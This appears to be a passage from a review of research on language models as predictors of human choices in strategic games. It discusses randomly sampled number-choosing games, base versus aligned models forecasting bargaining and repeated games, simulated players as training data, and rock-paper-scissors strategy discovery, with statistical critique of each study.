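Researchers chose all the games in the previous section by hand. These games may share some feature that makes play easy to predict, so a model's success on them is weak evidence that it will predict play in other games. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes an example from earlier work by Liang and Drew Fudenberg. The level-1 model predicted play in existing laboratory games very well. Fudenberg and Liang then trained an algorithm to recognise games where the model would fail, used it to choose new games, and had people play them. The model predicted these people's choices poorly.

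A researcher can define a family of games, draw some of them at random and have people play those. The drawn games differ from the rest only by chance, so a model's average score for predicting play in them estimates its average for the whole family, with a margin of error that the researcher can calculate. The estimate holds even if some of the games appeared in a language model's training data, because such games make up about the same share of the sample as of the family. It applies only to the average for that family, not to individual games or to games outside it.

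### Six parameters and eleven bonus rules

Manning and Horton built their family of games by varying the 11–20 game. In every game, two players each choose a whole number between two limits without seeing the other's choice. Each player gets guaranteed points that depend on their own number, and sometimes a bonus that depends on both numbers.

| Parameter | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Lowest number | 1 to 20 |
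| Highest number | 5 to 20 above the lowest |
| Size of the bonus | 1 to 20 points |
| Gap, which some bonus rules use | 1 to 4 |
| Guaranteed points | The number chosen, that number plus or minus 1 or 2, or a costless version |
| Bonus rule | One of eleven |

Four bonus rules use the gap. They reward a player for choosing exactly that much less than the other player, exactly that much more, a number exactly that far away in either direction, or a number further away than that. The other seven rules pay the bonus when:

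- the two numbers are equal
- the two numbers are different
- their sum is even
- their sum is odd
- their sum equals the highest allowed number
- their sum is below the highest allowed number
- both players choose the lowest number

These rules produce very different games. Under some, both players can win the bonus at once, and under others only one can. A bonus for choosing different numbers is almost automatic, while a bonus for a sum equal to the highest number is impossible if the numbers run from 11 to 20.

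The parameters give 1,689,600 combinations, but changing the gap has no effect under seven of the rules. Manning and Horton count 883,320 games after removing the duplicates. Multiplying out their table gives 883,200, but the difference is too small to matter.

In one of the randomly drawn games, each player chose a number from 7 to 22 and got that many points plus one. Both players got 2 extra points if their numbers differed by more than 4. A player who chooses 22 gets at least 23 points. Against an opponent who chooses 22, choosing 17 wins the bonus but gives only 18 + 2 = 20 points. Choosing 22 gives more points than any other number whatever the opponent does, so in the only equilibrium both players choose it.

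### The experiment

Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games from a new family and tested the weighted agents on them. They had fitted these agents to the basic 11–20 game months before they created the family. A hundred weighted agents played each game once, and the baseline agent played each game 100 times. The researchers preregistered the design, the analysis and all the AI answers before collecting any human choices.

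They then recruited 4,500 people through Prolific and assigned each one at random to a single game. Participants passed an attention check, worked out the points for a hypothetical outcome, and chose a number. Each received $0.50, and one in a hundred also received a dollar per point, an average of $23. After the planned exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained, or just under three people per game.

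### From three choices to one score

The score for each game is the per-person log-likelihood ratio. If $m$ people played game $s$ and chose $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and two forecasts A and B gave those choices probabilities $P_A$ and $P_B$, the score is

$$\hat\Lambda_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\ln P_A(y_j) - \ln P_B(y_j)\big]$$

Forecast A always comes from the weighted agents, so a positive score means that they gave more probability to what people did than the other forecast did. The final result is the plain average of $\hat\Lambda_s$ over all the games.

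To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the three players of the 7–22 game chose 22, 22 and 17, and that 60 of the 100 weighted agents chose 22 and 10 chose 17. Smoothing with 20% random play turns each forecast probability $p$ into $0.8p + 0.2/16$, because the game has 16 options. The agents' forecast probability of 22 becomes $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.0125$, or 49.3%.

| Forecast | Probability of 22 | Probability of 17 | Average log probability of 22, 22, 17 |
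|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted agents (invented) | 49.3% | 9.3% | −1.27 |
| Nash equilibrium | 81.3% | 1.3% | −1.60 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, average of 1.5 steps | 79.1% | 1.4% | −1.58 |
| Equal shares for all 16 numbers | 6.3% | 6.3% | −2.77 |

The agents' score against equilibrium is −1.27 − (−1.60) = 0.33, which means that on average they gave each person's choice about 1.4 times as much probability as equilibrium did. Equilibrium gave more probability than the agents to 22, which two people chose, but far less to 17, which one person chose.

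If the third person had also chosen 22, the agents' score would have been −0.50. With so few players, one person's choice can decide which forecast scores better on a game, so only the average over many games is informative.

### Why many games with few players

The average is a sound estimate under three assumptions. The researchers must draw the games at random, and every game in the family must have some chance of being drawn. People must be assigned to games at random and choose independently. Neither forecast may give zero probability to a choice that people make, and the log ratios must have a finite variance. The researchers' procedure ensures the first two, and smoothing ensures the third.

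In any one game, the average score over a few randomly assigned players is an unbiased but noisy estimate. Because the games are also drawn at random, averaging over them gives an unbiased estimate for the whole family. Each game contributes one independent score, so with many games the central limit theorem gives the margin of error.

The variance of the result has two parts. If $\Lambda(x)$ is the score that game $x$ would have with unlimited players, $V_x$ is the variance of the log ratio from person to person in that game, and $n$ is the number of games, then

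$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}\big[\Lambda(x)\big] + \mathrm{E}\left[\frac{V_x}{m_x}\right]\right)$$

The first part arises because a forecast does better in some games than in others, and only more games can reduce it. The second part arises because each game has few players. If every game has $m$ players, the second part equals the average of $V_x$ divided by the total number of players, $nm$. Spreading a fixed number of people over more games therefore shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

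The standard error in the comparison with equilibrium was 0.027. Assuming half the variance came from each part, the standard error would have been about 0.14, five times as large, if the same 4,249 people had played only 30 games, with about 142 people per game.

But three choices reveal very little about any single game. Zhu and colleagues had about 39 people per game instance, so they could compare forecast shares with observed ones, which isn't possible here. Manning and Horton also have no estimate of the best achievable score. They considered training a machine-learning model as a benchmark, but had no large dataset of similar games to train it on. The results therefore show which forecast did better, but not how much better a forecast could do.

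### The agents against four benchmarks

The weighted agents beat every benchmark on average. The researchers' main results, with 20% smoothing, are:

| Benchmark | Mean log ratio | Probability per choice, agents relative to benchmark | Games in which the agents did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.43 | 1.54 times | 72% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.39 | 1.48 times | 64% |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.32 | 1.38 times | 62% |
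| Equal shares for every number | 0.20 | 1.22 times | 64% |

All four differences are far larger than chance would produce. The percentages in the last column probably understate how often the agents are better, because noise from having three players per game pushes them towards 50%.

The agents' smallest margin is over equal shares, the benchmark with no theory. Subtracting the log ratios in the table shows how the other benchmarks compare with equal shares. The agents beat equal shares by 0.20 and the cognitive hierarchy model by 0.39, so equal shares beat the cognitive hierarchy model by about 0.20. Equal shares also beat the baseline agent by 0.23 and equilibrium by about 0.13. The margins for equal shares are calculated from the published averages, and Manning and Horton do not report them. The equilibrium figure is approximate because their software failed to find an equilibrium in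 just under 1% of the games.

The agents therefore improve on equal shares by a factor of about 1.22 per choice, so a number that gets 8% under equal shares would typically get about 10% from the agents. This is a gain on games that the agents were not fitted to, but it is much smaller than the comparison with the baseline agent suggests.

The agents did significantly better than equal shares under seven of the eleven bonus rules, with no significant difference under the other four. In a regression by Manning and Horton, the agents' estimated margin over equal shares grows by about 0.017 for each extra number a player can choose.

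### The effect of the smoothing

Manning and Horton repeated the analysis with other amounts of random play, and the weighted agents beat all the benchmarks every time. The table below shows each forecast's advantage over equal shares, calculated from their figures. A negative number means equal shares did better.

| Random play mixed in | Weighted agents | Nash equilibrium | Baseline agent | Cognitive hierarchy |
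|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | −0.82 | −0.56 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 0.15 | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 30% | 0.22 | 0.05 | −0.13 | −0.20 |

The last column stays the same because the researchers never smooth the cognitive hierarchy model, and smoothing can't change equal shares. This makes the column a useful check on the subtraction.

Equilibrium's predictions improve quickly as noise is added, and at 30% noise they beat equal shares. About 54% of people chose a number that equilibrium gave no probability, so the forecast for them depends only on the amount of noise. Everyone else's contribution to the score changes slowly and follows a clear trend. Extending that trend gives a rough estimate of 0.26 for equilibrium's best score, reached with about two-thirds random play. The same method gives the weighted agents a best score of about 0.22. So equilibrium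 with the right amount of noise might have predicted these choices about as well as the agents did.

That comparison benefits from using the human data to set the noise, whereas the agents scored 0.20 without any tuning to these games. Still, it suggests that the agents beat equilibrium largely because they spread their forecasts more widely, not because they better predict which number people prefer.

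The number the agents rated most likely was the one a person chose 24% of the time, compared with 17% for the baseline agent. Picking at random would succeed about 8.5% of the time, since the games have between 6 and 21 options. Equilibrium's top choice was right 30% of the time and the cognitive hierarchy model's 28.5%, though some of the equilibrium figure could come from ties, because mixed equilibria can give several numbers the same probability. Even so, the two theories seem to be good at finding the most popular number but far too confident that everyone will choose it.

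### Other objections to the comparison

The cognitive hierarchy model may have predicted badly because Manning and Horton set its average number of reasoning steps to the usual 1.5. They argue that without data from the new games they had to rely on the literature. But the literature also includes Wright and Leyton-Brown's much lower estimates, which imply that 55–60% of players choose at random and would have made the model's predictions much less confident. The published results don't show how the model would have scored with those estimates.

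The researchers added the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model after preregistration, when readers of an early version suggested it. They already had the human data by then, but they used the model's standard parameter value. Tuning it would have been a serious concern. In the robustness checks, extra noise improved the agents' predictions. The researchers did not add noise to the cognitive hierarchy model because it already includes random players, so it could not benefit in the same way.

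The games were not drawn quite uniformly either. A mistake in removing duplicates made the seven rules without a gap too common, at about 8.6% of draws each. The paper gives 0.010 as the probability of each of the other four rules, which must be a typo for 0.10, since the total would otherwise be only 64%. Games that use the gap therefore made up about 40% of the sample, although they are about 70% of the family, so the average gives them less weight than it would if every game in the family counted equally. Manning and Horton acknowledge the mistake in removing duplicates but say the results depend little on the rule, since the agents did not do significantly worse than any benchmark under any of the eleven.

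A larger limit is that all the games are variations of one game. They are all symmetric, use nearly the same wording and ask for a number, and none has a table of separate payoffs like those in the 2×2 games. A random sample of these games, no matter how large, can't show how the agents would do in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a bargaining game. The people also all came from one recruitment website, and the agents all ran on GPT-4o. The researchers claim a guarantee only for their own family of games, though they expect similar methods to work on other strategic games.

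### How fitted models carry over to new settings

The statistical approach resembles that of *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022), which fits models to one group's choices and tests them on another's. Its data come from 44 groups of participants in 14 published papers. Participants stated what guaranteed amount of money they considered equal in value to a lottery with two possible prizes, and did not play against anyone.

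Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories, expected utility and prospect theory, with two flexible machine-learning methods. When they trained and tested within the same group, the machine-learning methods had slightly lower errors in 38 of the 44 groups. But the economic theories did better when trained on one group and tested on another. The researchers divided each error by the lowest error that any of the models reached when fitted directly to the test group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

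The machine-learning methods failed because the new lotteries were unlike the old ones, not because the people were different. In 30 of the groups, participants had seen almost exactly the same lotteries, and all the methods carried over about equally well. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Fitting expected utility to that answer gives a measure of risk aversion, which predicts a value of about $10.80 for a lottery that pays $20 with probability 10% and $10 otherwise, close to the $11 in the example. A decision tree trained only on that answer predicts $3 again.

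This finding seems to conflict with the results from the number-choosing games, where two economic theories did worse than a prediction of equal shares and agents built on a language model did better. But Andrews and colleagues first fitted the theories to similar choices, while Manning and Horton used equilibrium and the cognitive hierarchy model without fitting them to such games. The weighted agents also combine both approaches, since their prompts describe a theory of reasoning and the language model applies it to rules written in plain words. Liang thinks more studies are needed to establish how widely economic models hold up better than flexible ones.

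The lottery study relies on a stronger assumption, because its 44 groups weren't a random sample from a defined population. Andrews and colleagues assume that published groups and future ones come from the same distribution, then check how the results change if they don't. Prospect theory kept its advantage in the worst cases under that check. Manning and Horton don't need the assumption for their games, because they drew the games at random.

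Andrews and colleagues also distinguish a model's typical error from its error in the next new setting. Researchers can estimate the typical error more precisely by adding settings, but the error in the next setting stays uncertain however many they have studied. In the number-choosing games, the agents' average advantage over equilibrium was 0.32 with a standard error of 0.027, but the scores of individual games had a standard deviation of about 1. Much of that spread comes from having three players per game, and some from real differences between games. In any particular new game, the agents are more likely than not to beat equilibrium, but they may not.

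## Predicting each move in repeated games

Only about three people played each of Manning and Horton's games, but they all faced the same choice. In repeated games, people rarely face the same choice, because their histories differ. By the fifth round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players have gone through one of 256 possible histories, and in a negotiation with written messages no two histories are alike. The forecaster then has to predict one person's next move instead of the share of people who make each choice.

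Researchers usually score such forecasts by coding each choice as 1 or 0 and correlating it with the forecast probability. Even a perfect forecaster gets a modest score this way. Suppose people cooperate with probability 30% at half the decision points and 70% at the other half. Someone who knew these probabilities exactly would still miss many choices. If the true probabilities have mean $\bar q$ and standard deviation $s$, the highest correlation that a forecaster can expect is

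$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}}$$

which in this example is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Researchers can't calculate the ceiling from real data, because each decision point occurs only once. A correlation of 0.4 could therefore be close to perfect or quite poor. It is also not comparable with the 0.89 that Llama reached on the Barcelona games, where each human rate averaged about 69 choices. The safest use of these correlations is to compare two forecasts of the same choices.

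### Four kinds of game and 120 pairs of models

Shapira and colleagues made this kind of comparison between base and aligned models, using 10,050 human decisions. More than half of the decisions come from GLEE, a collection of two-player games in which the players can send each other messages. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, had 13 language models play more than 80,000 of these games against one another, and also had people play against the models on a website. There are three kinds of game:

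- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects. Delay is costly. A player who loses 10% per round should value $50 in the next round at $45 now.
- In persuasion, a seller who profits from every sale recommends a product, and the buyer decides whether to buy it. They do this for 20 rounds, so a seller can build up or lose a reputation.
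- In negotiation, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price. Either can also walk away and trade with someone else at no gain.

The other 3,900 decisions come from the experiment that Binz and colleagues also used to test Centaur. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had 195 people play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option gives the first player 10 and the second player 7, and the other gives the first player 7 and the second player 10.

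To predict a decision, Shapira and colleagues gave a model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, and ended the text just before the word for the decision. They then read off the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives "accept" 54% and "reject" 36%, with the rest on other words, the predicted chance of acceptance is 54/(54 + 36), or 60%.

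They did this for 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same organisation. The models had between 135 million and 72 billion parameters. In each kind of game, the model whose forecasts correlated better with people's choices won the comparison. They dropped a comparison if either model put less than 80% of its probability on the decision words, or if both models had a correlation below 0.3.

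| Game | Human decisions | Comparisons kept, of 120 | Wins, base–aligned | Wins with no filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 79 | 75–4 | 100–20 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 36 | 32–4 | 87–33 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 26 | 25–1 | 94–26 |
| Repeated 2×2 games | 3,900 | 94 | 81–13 | 99–21 |
| All | 10,050 | 235 of 480 | 213–22 | 380–100 |

The base models lead with or without the filters, but their lead is much larger with them, at 9.7 to 1 compared with 3.8 to 1. The filters remove just over half of the comparisons, including most of those in persuasion and negotiation. Both filters have a sensible purpose. For example, many aligned models gave the decision words in the persuasion game almost no probability, so their forecasts there mean little.

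Shapira and colleagues also checked whether the text format explained the base models' lead. In the main comparison, the base models continued a plain text, while the aligned models got the conversation format used in their training. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both got the conversation format, which the base models had never been trained on. The format therefore accounts for part of the lead but not most of it.

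The researchers then tried 14 wordings on the bargaining and negotiation games. In some, they asked the model to predict what a participant had decided, and in others they gave it a selfish or an emotional persona. Ten of the wordings produced usable forecasts, and with these, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. The other four failed because the text ended in an ordinary phrase instead of a half-finished line of structured data, and base models then mostly gave the decision words almost no probability.

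### How large the advantage is

The tally counts a win the same whether the margin is 0.01 or 0.6, so the correlations are more informative. The table gives the correlations for three model pairs of different sizes, with the base model first.

| Pair | Bargaining | Persuasion | Negotiation | Repeated 2×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, −0.03 | 0.21, 0.22 | 0.35, −0.02 | 0.41, −0.15 |
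| Gemma 3 27B | 0.42, 0.08 | 0.36, 0.02 | 0.38, 0.04 | 0.47, 0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.23, −0.07 | 0.18, 0.13 | 0.24, −0.13 | 0.51, 0.34 |

The best base models reached correlations of about 0.45 in bargaining, 0.39 in persuasion, 0.42 in negotiation and 0.51 in the repeated 2×2 games. The gap between base and aligned models was large in bargaining and negotiation, where many aligned models had correlations near zero or below. It was much smaller in the repeated 2×2 games, although base models did better in 81 of the 94 comparisons. Their median advantage there was 0.04 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.11 among those with at least 14 billion.

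Shapira and colleagues report that base models' advantage over aligned models grows with size. They suggest that larger models learn more about human behaviour in their first training, which alignment then shifts. But in at least one family, Qwen 2.5 Coder, which comes in six sizes, the gap grows because the aligned models get worse. Between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, the base version's correlation in bargaining falls from 0.43 to 0.36, while the aligned version's falls from 0.18 to −0.02. The smallest base model in this family predicts negotiation best of all the models, with a correlation of 0.42.

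The researchers compared the models only with one another. A simple rule, such as "people accept larger shares more often", might also reach 0.4 in bargaining.

They also put the chance of such a lopsided result at less than one in $10^{40}$. That calculation treats the 235 comparisons as independent coin tosses, but all the models forecast the same decisions, 97 of the comparisons involve Qwen models, and some models appear in more than one pair. Base models clearly did better on these data, but the calculation greatly overstates the evidence that they do better in general.

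### Games without a history

Aligned models did better when there was no history to take into account. Shapira and colleagues kept 71 comparisons from the same test on Zhu and colleagues' 2,416 one-shot games. Aligned models won 57 of them and led in all 12 types of game. They also won 62 of 90 comparisons on a set of 1,001 choices between lotteries.

The same thing seemed to happen in the first round of the GLEE games. Aligned models led by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8. Of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.002, against 0.28 in negotiation and 0.21 in persuasion). The repeated 2×2 games add no evidence on this, because everyone starts from one of only two situations.

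The result for the one-shot games has a more serious problem. In the researchers' appendix, every model's correlation with human choices in these games lies between −0.13 and 0.16, so no pair could have passed the 0.3 filter, yet they count 71 valid pairs. Aligned models come out ahead there only slightly more often than base models, far less often than four times out of five. Many of the gaps are also no larger than about 0.02, which is how much chance alone moves a correlation near zero in a sample of 2,416 games.

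The near-zero correlations are also hard to reconcile with other results the researchers report. Human choices in these games correlate at 0.62 with the mixed Nash equilibrium, and the aligned models' forecasts correlate with it at 0.41, compared with 0.28 for base models. If the aligned forecasts were related to human choices only through the equilibrium, their correlation with those choices would be about 0.41 × 0.62, or 0.25. Either the appendix or the count probably contains an error, so the 4.1 to 1 ratio deserves little weight for now.

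If the near-zero figures are right, neither kind of model can forecast one-shot 2×2 games from next-word probabilities. That would fit the Barcelona games, where Cera Palatsi and colleagues found that Llama's choices looked almost random when it had to answer with only a label.

The lottery result is more reliable, because most models' correlations on lotteries are well above zero and many reach 0.7. But the pattern has exceptions there too. Base models did better in all five Qwen pairs with 32 billion parameters or more, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.81.

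### Why alignment might spoil a forecast

Shapira and colleagues attribute their findings to alignment training. Training moves the model towards the fair, cooperative and polite answers that human raters approve of, but people playing for money also bluff, retaliate and bear grudges. A model trained for approval would then predict how people think they should act, which the researchers call a normative bias.

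The mathematics of a common training method shows how this could happen. If a base model gives response $x$ the probability $P_0(x)$, and raters' approval of it is $r(x)$, the ideal result of the training is

$$P(x) \propto P_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets approval count for more. Suppose a base model expects a player to forgive a defection with probability 60% and to retaliate with probability 40%. If approval of forgiveness is one point higher and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of forgiveness by $e^2$, about 7.4. The aligned model then expects forgiveness 92% of the time.

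A preference for forgiveness among raters would explain a change in the average forecast better than a change in the correlation. If that preference were equally strong everywhere, the aligned model would predict more forgiveness at every decision point but still rank the decision points in the same order. Its correlation with people's choices might shrink but would hardly change sign. In bargaining, though, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation goes from 0.39 in the base version to −0.27 in the aligned version. Alignment must therefore have changed which offers the model predicts people will accept, and the researchers don't show how.

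"Normative" also covers both approved behaviour and equilibrium behaviour, which can be opposites. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the approved choice is to cooperate and the equilibrium choice is to defect. The proposed mechanism concerns approval, but the researchers' only direct measurement of a normative shift concerns equilibrium and comes from the one-shot games.

A rival explanation is that base models are better at continuing the pattern of a person's earlier choices, much as critics suspect of Centaur. This could matter in the persuasion and 2×2 games, but it explains bargaining poorly, because the first acceptance ends the game and a person's earlier answers can only have been refusals. Yet the base models' advantage is several times larger in bargaining than in the 2×2 games. The researchers tried to test the idea directly by removing the history from the text, but at most five pairs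 passed their filters.

Bargaining theory suggests another reason why the first round could be different. If both players lose 10% per round, know this about each other and have no deadline, then in equilibrium the first proposer asks for about 53% and the other player accepts at once. A model that has learned this textbook solution would be least useful for predicting people who are still bargaining in the second round, because they have already departed from the equilibrium.

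Models also seem to miss differences between games that might matter to people. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), researchers had language models play a game in which two players take turns to either take 75% of a resource, leaving 25% for the other, or pass. If neither player takes, both get nothing in one version and half each in the other. The models' choices were nearly deterministic, and most models played the two versions alike. Choices depended more on which model was playing than on the version or the wording. The researchers concluded that models in their default state are unsuitable for pilot studies, and tried to make them play more like people by telling them how much to care about the other player's payoff.

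Researchers can't apply the results on base models to most of the models they use as simulated subjects. The method needs a public base version, and GPT-4o, which Manning and Horton used, has none. The largest models tested have 72 billion parameters. The method also reads the forecast without letting the model reason first, which may handicap aligned models.

### Training a predictor on simulated players

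Language models can also supply training data for a separate predictor. In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2026) had aligned language models play thousands of games as simulated subjects. They then trained small conventional models on the simulated choices and tested these predictors on human choices.

In their game, a travel agent shows the player one of a hotel's seven reviews. The hotel counts as good if its seven scores average at least 8 out of 10. The player gets a point for going to a good hotel or for avoiding a bad one, and the agent gets a point whenever the player goes. The human data, 71,579 decisions by 210 people, come from a phone app in which six programs with fixed rules played the agent. One always showed the best review, and another showed the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Each game lasted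 ten rounds against the same agent, so players could learn how far to trust it.

The best predictor that used no human data was a small neural network trained on 4,096 simulated players from Qwen 2 72B. It got 79.1% of people's choices right, which beat the same network trained on 110 real people by less than two percentage points. To judge that figure, it helps to know two others:

- People went to the hotel about 1.4 times for every time they stayed at home. Always predicting that they would go would therefore be right about 58% of the time.
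- The researchers also trained the network on artificial players who looked only at how positive the current review was and ignored the agent's record. That network was right 76.6% of the time.

So most of the accuracy comes from reading the review, and simulating the whole game adds about 2.5 points.

The result also depends on the choice of model. With 1,024 simulated players, data from Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 77.3% accuracy. Data from the other three models, Chat-Bison and two versions of Llama 3, gave between 71.5% and 75.8%, worse than the network that learned only from the tone of the reviews. More simulated players did not make up for a poor simulator, since accuracy with Llama 3 8B stayed near 72% whether the network learned from 64 players or from 4,096. Shapira and colleagues identified Qwen as the best source by testing on people, so a forecaster with no human data could easily have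 picked a worse one.

Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, the worst simulator, on the choices of only 110 people improved its own forecasts from 74.7% to 79.6%. A network trained on its simulated players reached 80.1%, the best result in the study.

All these percentages are hit rates, which don't reflect how confident each forecast was. Networks trained only on simulated players gave less reliable probabilities than those trained on people. The researchers measured this by expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, if hotel visits forecast at 80% happen 65% of the time, the gap is 0.15. The network trained on the fine-tuned Llama's players had an average gap of 0.15, and adding the 110 people's real choices to its training data cut this to 0.08 without changing the hit rate.

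Memory of earlier rounds mattered here too. When the fine-tuned Llama could see only the last one or two rounds, its simulated players became less useful for training. Sources whose players reacted to recent rounds as people do also tended to produce better predictors, though the comparison covers only seven sources.

These results are compatible with the finding that aligned models forecast multi-round play badly, because the hotel study tested no base models, and its aligned models played the game while another system learned to forecast from their play. The researchers also ran the same test on GLEE's persuasion games, training on games between language models and testing on 90 games with human buyers. People made almost twelve purchases for every refusal, so the researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked a purchase above a refusal. Predictors trained on 1,024 simulated games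 beat those trained on 72 human games, but every predictor scored below 0.75, where chance is 0.5.

### Learning what a particular player wants

People who watch someone play for a while usually get better at predicting that person. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do too. They used the Social Prediction Game, the game-watching task on which Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur. The task covers the same four types of game as the Barcelona experiment, according to Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*.

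Players have motives such as greed or risk aversion. One might cooperate whenever S is above P, like the pessimists in the Barcelona experiment. An observer who works this out after a few rounds can predict that player's moves in all the remaining games, including types of game that haven't come up yet.

The best models predicted moves almost as accurately as people did, but their accuracy did not improve over the rounds. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the models failed to pick up statistical patterns in the players' choices, whereas people inferred the motives behind those choices. If people improve with practice and models don't, similar average accuracy would mean that the models predict better than people in early rounds and worse in later ones, and people's lead would grow in a longer session.

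A second test used the Inspection Game, in which one player decides whether to shirk and the other whether to check. People, unlike the models, could apply what they had learned about a player in the first game to this one.

Models can detect simpler patterns. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the Battle of the Sexes against a program that alternated between the two options, a common way for people to share the better payoff. When they also asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round on, and when it only watched the game as an outsider, it was right from the third. But GPT-4 did not use this ability when it played. It kept choosing its own preferred option and so failed to coordinate half the time. It began to alternate only when the researchers had it predict the other player's move before each choice.

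A model's play can also resemble people's on one measure and differ on another. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) reports no significant difference between people's and GPT-5's earnings in the Inspection Game. But how often players switched between options varied much more among people than among the models, as in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' network games.

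### Human data recorded against machines

All 10,050 decisions in the comparison of base and aligned models come from games that people played against software, not against other people. In GLEE, the opponents were language models with human names, such as Alice, and the website did not identify them as models. Akata and colleagues told their participants that the opponent might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. In the hotel game, the agents were programs with fixed rules.

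In their comparison of base and aligned models, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their participants played against language models rather than people. They argue that this matters less because participants did not know for certain what they were playing against. This addresses the concern that people treat a machine differently when they know it is one. But a person's choices also depend on what the opponent has done, and language models produce different histories of play than people do.

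In Akata and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once, even if that player cooperated in every later round. A person who defects once against such an opponent may face defection for the rest of the game. In games between people, cooperation can resume after a defection because one of the players may relent. Data from games against GPT-4 probably contain few such recoveries, so a model's ability to predict them remains untested. Unforgiving play may also make people easier to predict, since the only sensible reply to constant defection is to defect.

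The experiment also showed that people play differently when the model's prompt changes. Some participants played against unmodified GPT-4, and others against a version prompted to predict their move before choosing its own. Against the second version, people coordinated more often and scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes, and mutual cooperation was slightly more common in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were also more likely to believe that their opponent was human. The participants, payoffs and number of rounds were comparable, so these differences came from the prompt.

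In GLEE, Shapira and colleagues found that human players did either better than all the language models or worse than all of them, depending on the game and the role. This is another reason to expect that two people bargaining with each other would make different offers from those that the participants had to answer.

None of this is a problem for someone who wants to forecast how customers will deal with an automated sales agent, because the data come from nearly that situation. But it limits claims about reciprocity, retaliation and reputation between people, which Shapira and colleagues give as the reason base models predict better. A direct test would be to repeat the comparison on games between people, such as the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma experiment that Gao and Raffo used, in which some participants kept the same human partner throughout.

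## Whether models that match human choices reason as people do

Two players can make the same choices for different reasons, and a score based only on choices treats them as identical. For example, one player might pick each move in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die, while another plays rock, paper and scissors in a repeating order. Over 300 rounds, both choose each move about a third of the time, so a forecast of equal shares fits both. An opponent who looks for patterns will beat the second player in almost every round but has no advantage against the first.

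A model that comes close to human play without reasoning as people do may stop matching people when the game changes. The fine-tuned models in the Princeton thesis, for example, came close by lowering their confidence uniformly.

### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared people with language models in repeated rock-paper-scissors. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The human data come from a 2024 experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in games of up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. A player who worked out a bot's pattern could beat it. Seven bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats the person's last move, 90% of the time. The other eight counted patterns in the person's play to predict the next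 move and tried to beat it.

Four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the openly available GPT OSS 120B) played matched games, 20 each against every bot. They were instructed to consider the opponent's strategy and choose the best move, so they served as baseline agents that tried to win rather than imitate people.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People won at about the chance rate against the three most complex fixed-rule bots, while these models did so only against the most complex one. GPT OSS 120B looked more human because it also won at about the chance rate against those three bots, but its win rate fell as the games went on, while people's rose.

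To look for the processes behind these results, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer programs. The search starts from a short program that gives each move an equal chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrites the program repeatedly, with earlier versions and their scores in its prompt. Each program takes in the last round's moves and points, updates a memory, and returns a probability for each possible next move. AlphaEvolve fits the program's numerical settings, such as how fast it forgets, to the recorded games. Programs score higher for giving high probability to the moves played in games left out of the fitting, and for having simple code.

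Wang and colleagues compared the best programs with three other forecasts, on games that the search had not used:

- Nash equilibrium gives each move a probability of one third.
- A learning model from economics, which the researchers extended for this study, keeps separate scores for each move after every possible history of the last two rounds.
- A recurrent neural network can pick up almost any pattern in a sequence, but is hard to interpret.

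All the fitted models predicted both people and language models much better than equilibrium did. The programs beat the learning model on all five sets of players. They did about as well as the neural network on people and GPT OSS 120B, and better on the other three language models.

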